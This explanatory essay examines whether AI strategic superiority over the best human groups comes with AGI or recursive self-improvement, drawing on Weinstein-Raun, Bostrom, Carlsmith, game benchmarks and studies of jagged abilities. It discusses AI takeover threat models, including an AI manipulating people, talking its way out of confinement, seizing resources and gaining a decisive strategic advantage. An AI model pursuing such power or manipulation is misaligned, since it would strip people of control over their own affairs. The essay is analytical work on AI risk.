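# Does strategic superiority arrive with artificial general intelligence or self-improving AI, or separately from them?

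## What would it mean for an AI to be strategically superior to human groups?

Strategic superiority is a proposed milestone in AI development at which an AI agent does better than the best human groups at pursuing real-world goals against opposition. An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal, for instance by sending messages, spending money or running programs, rather than only answering questions. The best human groups include well-run companies, military general staffs and able governments. To beat them, an agent would have to forecast events, win people over, plan years ahead, gather resources and change course when a rival did something unexpected.

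Forecasts about AI are more often about two other milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Many writers on the subject assume that strategic superiority arrives with one of these or very soon after. They may be right, but these abilities might not develop together. Strategic superiority could come later, if an AI could do the work of a whole research laboratory but still lost a negotiation to a competent trade union. It could also come earlier, if an AI learned to win such negotiations while it was still unable to do half of what an office worker does in a week. How much warning people would get before facing an AI that can outmanoeuvre them depends on whether strategic superiority comes before,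 with or after the other milestones.

### A milestone for losing control

The milestone comes from Benjamin Weinstein-Raun's *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Weinstein-Raun asked when humanity should count as having "lost the game" against AI agents. AGI and superintelligence seemed poor answers because those concepts were designed to be neutral about which abilities matter. Weinstein-Raun proposed watching instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, which surpass the best human groups at strategic action in the real world.

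According to Weinstein-Raun, what makes for good strategy depends on the setting, and in the present one it takes at least three kinds of skill. An agent has to model and predict some broad part of the world, especially people and organisations. For example, it might need to predict how a regulator will respond to a threat or which faction of a board will give way. It also needs social skill, which includes persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition-building. Finally, it has to plan and acquire resources over years, adjusting as things change. The best chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills, and Weinstein-Raun worries most about attempts to build machines to do those jobs.

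The post uses a Rubik's Cube to show how strategic superiority differs from AGI. An AI that is clumsy with a cube would fail some definitions of AGI, yet it could pay or persuade a person to solve any cube it needed solved. The example is weaker than it looks because most current definitions of AGI leave out manual skill, but the reasoning is sound. An agent that can hire and persuade people can make up for most gaps in its own abilities. A lack of strategic skill is harder to make up for by hiring, because the agent would still have to judge the strategists' advice and loyalty.

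Weinstein-Raun also claims that existential risk from AI agents will not arrive before agents with human-level strategic ability, and will probably follow soon after them. Humans would then be safe only if the agents' goals were compatible with human interests, or if people understood the agents' capabilities well enough to enforce limits on them. Otherwise, humans would be "more like pawns than players", even if nothing dramatic happened at first. The post is best read as proposing a milestone to watch, since it gives little support for the claim that the risk would follow soon, and Weinstein-Raun concedes that the milestone is about as vague as its rivals.

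### How the definition of AGI changes the question

Whether strategic superiority arrives with AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten equally weighted abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard psychological model behind modern intelligence tests. On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

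Very little of that score concerns strategy. Planning and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) are two of the five parts of "on-the-spot reasoning", which counts for a tenth of the score. The score does not cover persuasion, delegation or the acquisition of resources. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that their standard is a typical educated person, not the pooled skill of all such people. A system could therefore reach 100% and still be worse at strategy than a military general staff. An AI could also be superior at strategy and fall short of AGI because it lacked an unrelated ability that the score includes, such as keeping a musical beat.

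*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), in its review of competing definitions, points out that psychometric tests of this kind also leave out autonomous agency and do not settle whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A system that answered every question about negotiation correctly might pass without ever conducting a negotiation.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI more broadly, as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a description that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises. Running an election campaign is such a task, so AGI in this sense includes strategic ability at some human level, though it is unclear which human's. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people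 differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. The objection applies equally to "the best groups of humans", whose abilities rise whenever they get better tools, including AI.

Whether artificial general intelligence includes strategic superiority can depend on small differences in how generality is defined. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality on a scale whose fourth level is success across the majority of human cognitive domains and whose fifth is success across all of them. Strategy may be one of the domains missing at the fourth level, but it must be included at the fifth. Weinstein-Raun accepts that a system better than the best human at everything is, by definition, better than the best human at strategy. Such a system might still not be better than the best human group, although it could form a group of its own if it can run many copies of itself.

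A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive domains, would almost by definition be strategically superior to human groups. Bostrom (2014) holds in *Superintelligence* that a full-blown superintelligence would greatly excel at strategy and at everything else that matters for gaining power. This doesn't tell us when strategic superiority would arrive, because strategy could have been the first of the system's abilities to pass the human level or the last.

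The same problem can arise with the word "intelligence". Bostrom at one point defines it as skill at "prediction, planning, and means–ends reasoning in general". If this is what increases when AI improves, strategic skill increases too, because the definition makes the two nearly the same. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the book for switching between this sense and others, including one closer to what IQ tests measure. Evidence that a machine is becoming more intelligent in the IQ sense, or better at mathematics and code, is not by itself evidence that it is getting better at beating opponents.

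Recursive self-improvement raises the difficulty in a mathematical form. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power", or skilled effort, going into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the system itself, from the project building it and from the rest of the world. When the system's own contribution exceeds the other two together, it passes what Bostrom calls the crossover point, and strong self-improvement begins. In one illustration, outside effort alone has been doubling the system's capability every 18 months, with resistance falling in inverse proportion to capability. If resistance goes on falling that way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable.

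Bostrom offers these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, and the shape of the resistance curve is unknown. More importantly here, I is a single number. The equation has no separate terms for the ability to design a better chip and the ability to persuade a minister, so it cannot show that the two improve together. Someone who expects self-improvement to lead to strategic superiority has to assume that they do.

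### Strategy as one power among several

Elsewhere in the book Bostrom does break ability into parts. He argues that an IQ or other test score would tell us little about what a superhuman machine could achieve, so it makes more sense to list the tasks that matter for gaining power and ask which of them a system can do. A system that sufficiently excels at one of these tasks has the corresponding "superpower".

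| Superpower | Skills behind it | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research into improving cognition | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals, overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion | Recruit helpers, sway states and organisations, talk its way out of confinement |
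| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Take computing power, money or control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Build weapons and surveillance, expand into space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buy influence, services and hardware |

Strategic superiority in Weinstein-Raun's sense combines the rows for strategizing and social manipulation with the part of economic productivity that consists of acquiring resources. Intelligence amplification, the skill used in recursive self-improvement, has its own row. So even in the book most associated with the idea of an intelligence explosion, getting better at building AI and getting better at strategy are different achievements. Inferring one from the other takes a further argument, which Bostrom supplies.

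Bostrom was unsure how far the powers could exist separately in practice. Any one of them might be "AI-complete", meaning as hard to build as general AI. Yet Bostrom could imagine a large collective of human-like minds that had overwhelming economic productivity but no special skill at strategy, or an engineering AI that designed new molecular machines but lacked skill in other areas. Strategic skill could also lead to general intelligence, since an AI that was good at strategy first might arrange for human researchers to concentrate on improving it.

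Bostrom and Weinstein-Raun use different standards of comparison, which affects what would count as the arrival of strategic superiority. Bostrom says an agent has the superpower of intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, and he concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Weinstein-Raun asks only that an agent beat the best human groups. Ten rival AI agents could all do that at once without any of them being close to ruling anything.

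Carlsmith (2021) offers a third set of criteria in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

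The last of these sounds like strategic superiority but is much weaker. An AI can understand, as any employee can, that controlling a company's servers would help it, without being better than the company at getting control of them. Advanced capability does not have to include strategy either, since a machine that excelled at chemistry would count as one of Carlsmith's systems if it also planned and understood power. Such systems could therefore exist before strategically superhuman agents do. They might gain power through new technology or through their numbers, since Carlsmith considers the combined effect of many systems and puts less weight than some others on self-improvement or on one actor coming to dominate. The two accounts' human benchmarks are closer than their wording suggests. Carlsmith compares AI with "the best humans", but acknowledges in a footnote that the most powerful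 human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, and that AI agents can also form groups and use technology.

### Reasoning, action and dominance

Discussions of strategic superiority often conflate three things: thinking well about strategy, acting well with real resources, and coming to dominate. In the comments under Weinstein-Raun's post, Ozzie Gooen, who writes about AI and forecasting, imagined a small agent on a laptop, with goals nobody had checked and very little money, and observed that humanity would not have lost because of it. Weinstein-Raun replied that such an agent would not meet the definition. The definition concerns action in a situation, so an agent in a perfectly sealed simulation has no strategic power, and an agent on a laptop counts only if it has the means to rival the most capable human groups.

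This answers the objection, but if resources are part of the definition, the date at which strategic superiority arrives depends partly on what people hand over to the AI. A company could own a model that planned better than any general staff and keep it away from money, accounts and employees. The world would then have superhuman strategic reasoning but no strategically superhuman agent, and the company could change that in an afternoon by deciding to give the model access. A mediocre planner with an enormous budget might meanwhile beat most human groups, and observers would learn very little about its skill. Measuring skill therefore requires giving the AI and the human team the same starting capital, information and opponents, while judging danger requires looking at the resources the agent has or could get.

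An AI could be strategically superior to human groups without dominating them. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the extreme case, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. Whether a project gains one depends on its rivals' progress as well as its own. Bostrom compared six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite, and found that the leader was between one and 60 months ahead of its nearest follower. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, a lead of that size would be decisive. If it took decades, several projects would probably make the transition at the same time. For a transition of intermediate length, the outcome depends largely on whether progress speeds up near the end. Suppose the transition takes a year, with nine months to reach the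 crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence while its rival was still three months short of the crossover.

The capability needed to dominate the world also depends on the era. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, notes that a technology sufficient in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world can require much more than destroying it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, accordingly defined a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An agent could reach that threshold without being better at strategy than the best human groups, because human-level planning would be enough if the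 agent controlled a sufficiently destructive weapon.

A large advantage in ability also doesn't have to turn into control. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis making this point in a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them. In the discussion below the notes, one reader feared that an AI trader could gather trillions in assets and give its owners enormous power. Another replied that governments would close the electronic markets long before they tolerated that. Both took the trader's superhuman ability as given and disagreed only about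 what its opponents would do. How far superior strategy prevails when opponents can change the rules or use AI themselves is a separate dispute.

### The possible orders of arrival

Under these definitions, strategic superiority could arrive at about the same time as AGI or self-improvement, clearly before, years after, or never. Each possibility would look different from outside as it happened.

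If strategy comes with general ability, the models that lead in mathematics, programming and research should also lead in forecasting contests, negotiations and running businesses. Each new generation should also gain on the best human teams by roughly similar amounts in all of these. Self-improvement would allow a sharper test, because when AI research speeds up, results in contests against people should start improving faster soon afterwards. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, expects something similar. Commenting on Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, he argued that a mind not confined to "messy biology and a small skull" would outpace people fairly quickly in all domains.

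Lee's title describes the opposite expectation, in which strategy lags. AI would then do most of the work in laboratories while human teams still beat it in long-term contests against people. Its progress at strategy would depend more on how much real-world experience it could get than on how much computing power it had. Weinstein-Raun sketches one way this could happen. A very fast loop of AI research would leave little time for dealing with live humans, so the system would have to learn about them almost entirely "off-policy", from records of human behavior rather than by trying things and seeing how people responded. Weinstein-Raun doubts that this would prevent the system from reaching superhuman strategy within realistic resource limits, but does not rule it out.

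Strategic superiority would be hardest to notice from general benchmarks if it arrived before general intelligence. The signs would be systems that still failed at ordinary tasks but achieved better profits, forecasts and agreements than the best human groups. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a general reason to take this possibility seriously: many abilities that matter can come from general reasoning but do not require it. It suggests that the first chess program to surpass the grandmasters very likely still had worse intuition than they did and won by other means. But chess has a fixed board and exact rules, and how far other methods can make up for weaker intuition in real strategy is an open question.

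AI might also never gain much of a strategic edge. It might fail to overtake the best human groups, particularly if those groups use AI too and so keep raising the standard. Or it might plan and persuade measurably better than they do but get hardly any better results, because chance and opposition offset the advantage. In that second case, skill scores would keep rising while win rates and returns against strong opponents stayed flat. A long delay before AI gained an edge would look the same for years as a permanent failure to gain one. The only early sign that could distinguish them is whether the gap between AI and the best human groups, with resources held equal, is shrinking.

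Strategic skill has several parts, and they need not all arrive at the same time. Many forecasting questions resolve within weeks, so a system can practise on them and people can score its answers, whereas a five-year effort to build a coalition gives only one result, at the end. An AI might therefore surpass the best humans at prediction before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived, and surpass them at gathering allies and resources only long afterwards.

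## Does strategic skill come with general intelligence?

The simplest argument that strategic skill comes with general intelligence is that an AI better than the best humans at everything is, by definition, better at strategy too. Weinstein-Raun accepts this in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, but it shows only that superiority at strategy will arrive no later than superiority at everything. It could arrive much earlier, because other skills may take AI longer to master. Weinstein-Raun suggests that some of these could be irrelevant to strategy and yet harder for AI to achieve.

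Strategic superiority may not require every skill that AGI does. Solving a Rubik's Cube is unnecessary, and so are some purely mental skills. A campaign manager who needs a Basque translation or an opinion on tax law can pay someone else for it. The longer the list of abilities that AGI requires, the more plausible it is that strategic superiority comes first.

If AGI means something more modest, the argument does not even give a latest date for strategic superiority. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and the median person would lose to a competent general staff. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Such a system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts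 who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report fixes the year of the experts' technology because a group allowed to build a superintelligence first could pass any test. Strategic superiority has no fixed year, so the standard for it is today's best groups using today's AI.

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current models already are. Whether strategy will be one of them depends on how closely AI abilities rise together. The sceptical *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that an AI would be very likely to gain all of Bostrom's superpowers if "intelligence" means competence at nearly every human cognitive task, but very unlikely to if it means an IQ-like quantity or skill at planning. A commenter replied that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all our reasoning ability, and that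 an AI could improve on several variables at once. Researchers can use test scores to partly check how closely AI models' abilities rise together.

### A common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis, which grew out of this observation, to look for a few hidden variables that would account for the correlations among many scores. In human test batteries, the leading variable typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

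The pattern is stronger in language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

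*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most useful of these analyses for strategy because it includes tests of practical work. It uses a public leaderboard from July 2026 with twelve benchmarks. Four are economic benchmarks, which represent paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools, and the rest cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Models that do well in exams therefore also tend to do well at office work, though the match is close but imperfect. When Zhu held back an economic benchmark, a model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation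 in it, and three factors predicted 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

If strategic skill behaves like the economic benchmarks, it will rise with everything else. Whether that assumption is safe depends on why the scores rise together. Newer models are better at nearly everything, partly because laboratories work on nearly everything at once. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every score, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the correlation comes from laboratories' priorities, it would end if those priorities changed.

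Krakauer's results suggest how it might weaken. On four benchmarks, the main factor's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. By then, some developers had begun training models to reason at length, and those models pulled ahead on mathematics. The fall may be an accident of the small sample, and Zhu's much larger 2026 set still has one dominant factor. Krakauer also draws on an old dispute in psychology about what such a factor is. Spearman thought it was a single mental resource. Godfrey Thomson replied that a common factor would also appear if different tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. If Thomson's account fits language models, strategy will improve along with mathematics only to the extent that the two use the same abilities.

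### Transfer from broad training

Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a good deal of overlap. They start from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, meaning a world with a task in it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run. It predicts what will happen by weighing every computable hypothesis against what it has seen, and it uses those predictions to plan.

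Training a language model to predict vast amounts of text can be seen as a practical approximation of AIXI's predictor. Adding planning should then produce a general agent. The text includes lawsuits, diplomatic cables, memoirs of failed campaigns and transcripts of people haggling, so a good enough predictor would have to capture how people behave when they want different things. On this view, developers don't need to train the model in strategy separately.

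The report calls these arguments incomplete, and some of the gaps matter especially for strategy. AIXI is optimal on average over all environments, so it can do badly in any particular one, including ours. The original theory also leaves out rivals of equal ability, because AIXI can consider only computable worlds and a world containing a second AIXI is uncomputable. A 2025 extension of the theory deals with this. Genewein and colleagues also say that existing models are clearly weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, all of which are part of a campaign that lasts for years.

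Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, doubts that AI skills transfer between tasks as much as benchmark results suggest. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) he quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the progress to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and model answers for the skills that benchmarks test. Patel adds that people do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. If developers must pay experts to teach each skill separately, AI will gain strategic skill when someone pays for that training. Strategy would be harder to teach this way than tax, because nobody can write a model answer for a five-year struggle over a market and know that it is right.

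### A test with generated games

One way to test whether models can transfer strategic skill, rather than repeat what they practised in training, is to give them strategic problems that did not exist when they were trained. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that invents betting games. Each game is a two-player variant of poker in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each holds cards the other cannot see. The program varies the deck, the hands, the order of betting, the auctions and the scoring. In one game, each player starts with 10 chips and three cards from a deck of eight. The players bet and may risk a chip to peek at an opposing card. If either holds a pair, both then choose simultaneously to press, hold or bluff. At the end, each player loses three points for every King they hold.

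From 2,000 usable games the researchers picked 50 that differed as widely as possible. Twelve language models then played 40,412 matches. The models played every deal twice, with the seats exchanged, so that neither gained from the luck of the cards. The researchers estimated each model's strength from the equation

y = α(i) − α(j) + ε

where y is the chips that model i gains minus the chips that model j gains, the α terms are the two models' strengths and ε is chance. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72 chips per game and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, came last at −2.56. The top four were too close to rank with confidence, but newer and larger models generally did better. The distance between best and worst grew from 3.3 chips over all the games to 5.6 on the eight hardest, though part of that growth reflects higher stakes.

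Those ratings only compare models with one another. To get an absolute standard, the researchers solved 27 of the games by computing an equilibrium strategy, against which the best any player can do on average is break even. Five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. In the solved games, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as the best available move. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so it is unknown how close the models come to perfect play in them.

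General-purpose models reached this standard in games they had never seen, whereas the earlier champion systems at poker and Go were each built for a single game. Familiarity with poker does not seem to explain the models' ranking, because games less like the standard research versions of poker reproduced it just as well. Shadarevian and colleagues also built six games outside the betting family, which ten of the models played.

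| New game | What it involves | Rank correlation with the betting games |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Secret objectives, stealing, guarding, accusations | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Drafting cards from a shared market | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Board game | Hidden movement and secret goals on a hexagonal board | 0.79 |
| Market | Repeated competition between two producers | 0.78 |
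| Bargaining | A four-issue contract with private values | 0.82 |
| All six pooled | | 0.95 |

The bargaining results are the closest to strategy outside games. Models that were strong at betting claimed more of each deal. Betting skill was less closely tied to enlarging the total value that the two sides shared. The rank correlation there was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the models finished in the same order on both measures. With one exception, only the five weaker models ever accepted a deal worse than walking away.

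To test whether these results might just reflect better models being better at everything, the researchers compared them with LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. LMArena's ranking correlated with the pooled results of the six new games at 0.72. With that ranking held constant, results in the betting games still correlated with those in the new games at 0.90. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on LMArena but level with the fifth-placed model in the betting games. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on LMArena and first in the betting games.

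These results suggest that models have a strategic skill that carries over from one game to another and is not simply general capability. The carryover is well supported, but the evidence that the skill is distinct from general capability is weaker, because with only ten models the 95% interval for the figure of 0.90 runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena is also a poor stand-in for general capability, since voters reward style and helpfulness as well as reasoning. An average of hard benchmarks like Zhu's might account for more of the game results. If the games simply measure general capability, this kind of strategic skill will arrive with AGI. If they measure something partly separate, two laboratories with equally capable models could have models that differ in strategic skill, and one laboratory could get a strategically superior agent first.

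The study offers less evidence of skill in the social side of strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues had another AI model grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Reasoning about hidden cards went with higher winnings in the games where hidden cards mattered most, and planning ahead did so where later events mattered most. Reasoning about the opponent did not go with higher winnings, even in games where the opponent's habits mattered. In one of its worst stretches of play, GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out how often a perfect player would bluff in a small game, and it kept bluffing at that rate against Llama 3.3 70B even though Llama called every time and each bluff lost six chips.

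But every match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory of earlier ones, so they could hardly learn an opponent's habits. When told in advance how a programmed opponent would play, the models won about 0.7 chips more per game, and the frontier models won almost as much as possible. So they can use knowledge of an opponent, but the study did not test whether they can acquire it over repeated play. It also included no games with three or more players, where coalitions form, and no human players, so the results cannot show where a good negotiator or a team of good negotiators would have ranked.

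### When the rival is a group

Strategic superiority requires an AI to beat the best groups of humans, but Genewein and colleagues give reasons to think that an AI that only matches an individual is closer to this than it seems. Its operators can copy it together with everything it has learned, whereas a company needs years to train a second good negotiator. They can run the copies faster by adding computing power. The copies can also pool their experience directly, so what one learns in a meeting on Monday is available to all of them on Tuesday. In a human organisation, much of that knowledge is never shared and is lost when the person who has it leaves.

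The report estimates that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 is roughly 11, which the report rounds down). Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Owners who can run one copy of an AI today could then run ten billion copies, more than there are people. An AI that was merely a competent strategist might be copied into an organisation of competent strategists soon after it appeared, without becoming any more intelligent.

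It is harder to say how much better an organisation of copies would be at strategy than one copy. Copies add a great deal when the work divides into parts, such as watching a thousand companies or drafting replies to every faction in a dispute. They add less when the outcome depends on one judgement, because identical copies tend to judge alike. Shadarevian and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same prompt ten times in card-game positions where perfect play requires choosing at random, and it changed its answer in only 9% of those positions. Such copies would supply few second opinions, and a rival who had studied one could predict the rest. This matters little in the card games, where the researchers calculated that even an opponent who perfectly exploited GPT-6 Astra's habits in these positions would gain only about 0.02 chips per deal. Predictability could matter more in contests that depend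 more on surprise.

The advantage of speed is also limited because, as Genewein and colleagues note, economies and societies run in real time. A fast AI may still have to wait three weeks for a minister to answer a letter. Genewein and colleagues list a collective of AGIs as one of four routes to superintelligence, and say the behaviour of such collectives is poorly understood. The advantages of digital minds are therefore a good reason to expect a short interval between an AI that matches the best individual strategists and one that beats the best groups. They give much less reason to expect an AI of median ability to beat the best groups, since ten thousand median strategists are not obviously a match for an excellent general staff.

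### Jagged abilities

The main objection to the whole case is that AI abilities have been very uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. A model may solve a problem that would defeat most experts and then fail at one that looks no harder. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner gives several reasons to expect this to last, and nearly all of them suggest that strategy will be one of AI's weaker areas. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Toner's first example of a task without such a check is business strategy, where results take years to appear. AI also does best when users can give it all the relevant information as input, but a strategist often relies on things nobody has written down, such as which official to telephone and who owes whom a favour. Scientists use AI in a cooperative setting, while armed forces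 face an enemy with a strong incentive to make it fail. Toner also thinks AI will take longer to learn to manage a video call full of people with conflicting interests than to befriend one person by text.

Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. The objection is about the order in which it does so. If the objection is right, AI could be far ahead of people in research while still behind them in boardroom strategy.

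A small weakness can limit a whole system. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who helped popularise the idea of a jagged frontier, argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that a system is only as functional as its worst components, and gives poor memory as a persistent example. Weaknesses do more harm when an AI faces an opponent, who will search for them rather than run into them by accident as a customer would.

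*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt part of the usual reply that jaggedness will fade as models grow. The paper treats every possible task as a point on a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points, with an average density of λ, and estimates the answers in between. In a gap of length X, its average squared error is X/6. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ, twice the average across all gaps, and the expected error is 1/(3λ). Doubling the density halves the error but leaves the relative unevenness unchanged. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight, so that 80% of a walk across it is on the long, sagging spans. With twice as many supports, the spans are one metre and four, and the long ones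 still make up 80% of the walk.

Even so, the long spans are now half as long. Human groups have weak points too, and an AI only needs to have smaller ones. In Gans's model, jaggedness would therefore delay strategic superiority but not prevent it. Gans assumes that developers add knowledge evenly, and the delay could be much longer if they add it mainly where they can check the answers.

Attempts to measure the trend are at an early stage. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose scoring a model on each task by how many standard deviations it stands above or below the human average, and then taking the spread of those scores:

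J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z(i) − z̄)² )

N is the number of tasks, z(i) is the model's score on task i and z̄ is its average score. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would have a J of zero. In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, for a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which reduced J to 0.91. The example illustrates the method, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend. Morris and colleagues also suggest counting any score above three as three, so a model that passed that level on every task would have a J of zero however uneven it remained.

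Shadarevian and colleagues measured unevenness within strategy by how much each model's results varied between generated games with similar properties. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, varied most, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. The frontier models from spring 2026 lay between about 0.08 and 0.12. This fits the idea that models become less uneven as they become more capable, but DeepSeek V3.1, a middling player, was as steady as any of the frontier models, and the method cannot detect differences smaller than about 0.1.

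*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) provides broader evidence for the reply. In the study, experienced workers judged AI answers to thousands of tasks from across the labour market. It contrasts two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes from almost always failing at certain tasks to almost always succeeding within a few years. In a rising tide, it improves at most tasks together. The workers' ratings fitted a rising tide, with the average failure rate halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years and success falling only gradually as tasks got longer. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which summarises the research, describes sudden surges as the exception. If AI improves in this way, strategic skill would be less likely to lag behind other skills. But the tasks take a person between five minutes and 24 hours, so the ratings don't show whether AI is improving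 as steadily at plans that take years to carry out against opponents.

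## Would AI that improves AI research also become good at strategy?

Even if strategic skill does not come with general ability, an AI that excelled at AI research could acquire it deliberately. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a system that starts with only the skill of improving AI, which he calls intelligence amplification, can raise its own intelligence and then gain whatever other skills it lacks, including strategizing and social manipulation. The underlying idea is older. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that the statistician Irving John Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to rewrite itself would produce a series of ever better versions, an "intelligence explosion".

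The argument works because learning methods apply across subjects. A technique that lets a model learn from fewer examples would help it with contracts and election campaigns as well as with code. A superhuman AI researcher would find such techniques quickly. The AI or its owners could then treat strategy as a research problem by gathering records of past contests, building simulations, devising tests, training a successor and checking whether it wins.

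If nobody tries to make AI good at strategy, it will become good at it only to the extent that strategic skill improves along with its other abilities. That link matters less if somebody does try, but the system then needs something to learn from, and most of the objections concern whether it would have enough.

### How forecasts get from research to everything else

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. In it, AI automates coding, then AI research, and then becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. The group's later AI Futures Model follows a similar path and treats coding separately from "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are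 worth running.

| Milestone | Definition | What it implies about strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Nothing |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Skill at planning research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Strategy above the level of the best individuals |
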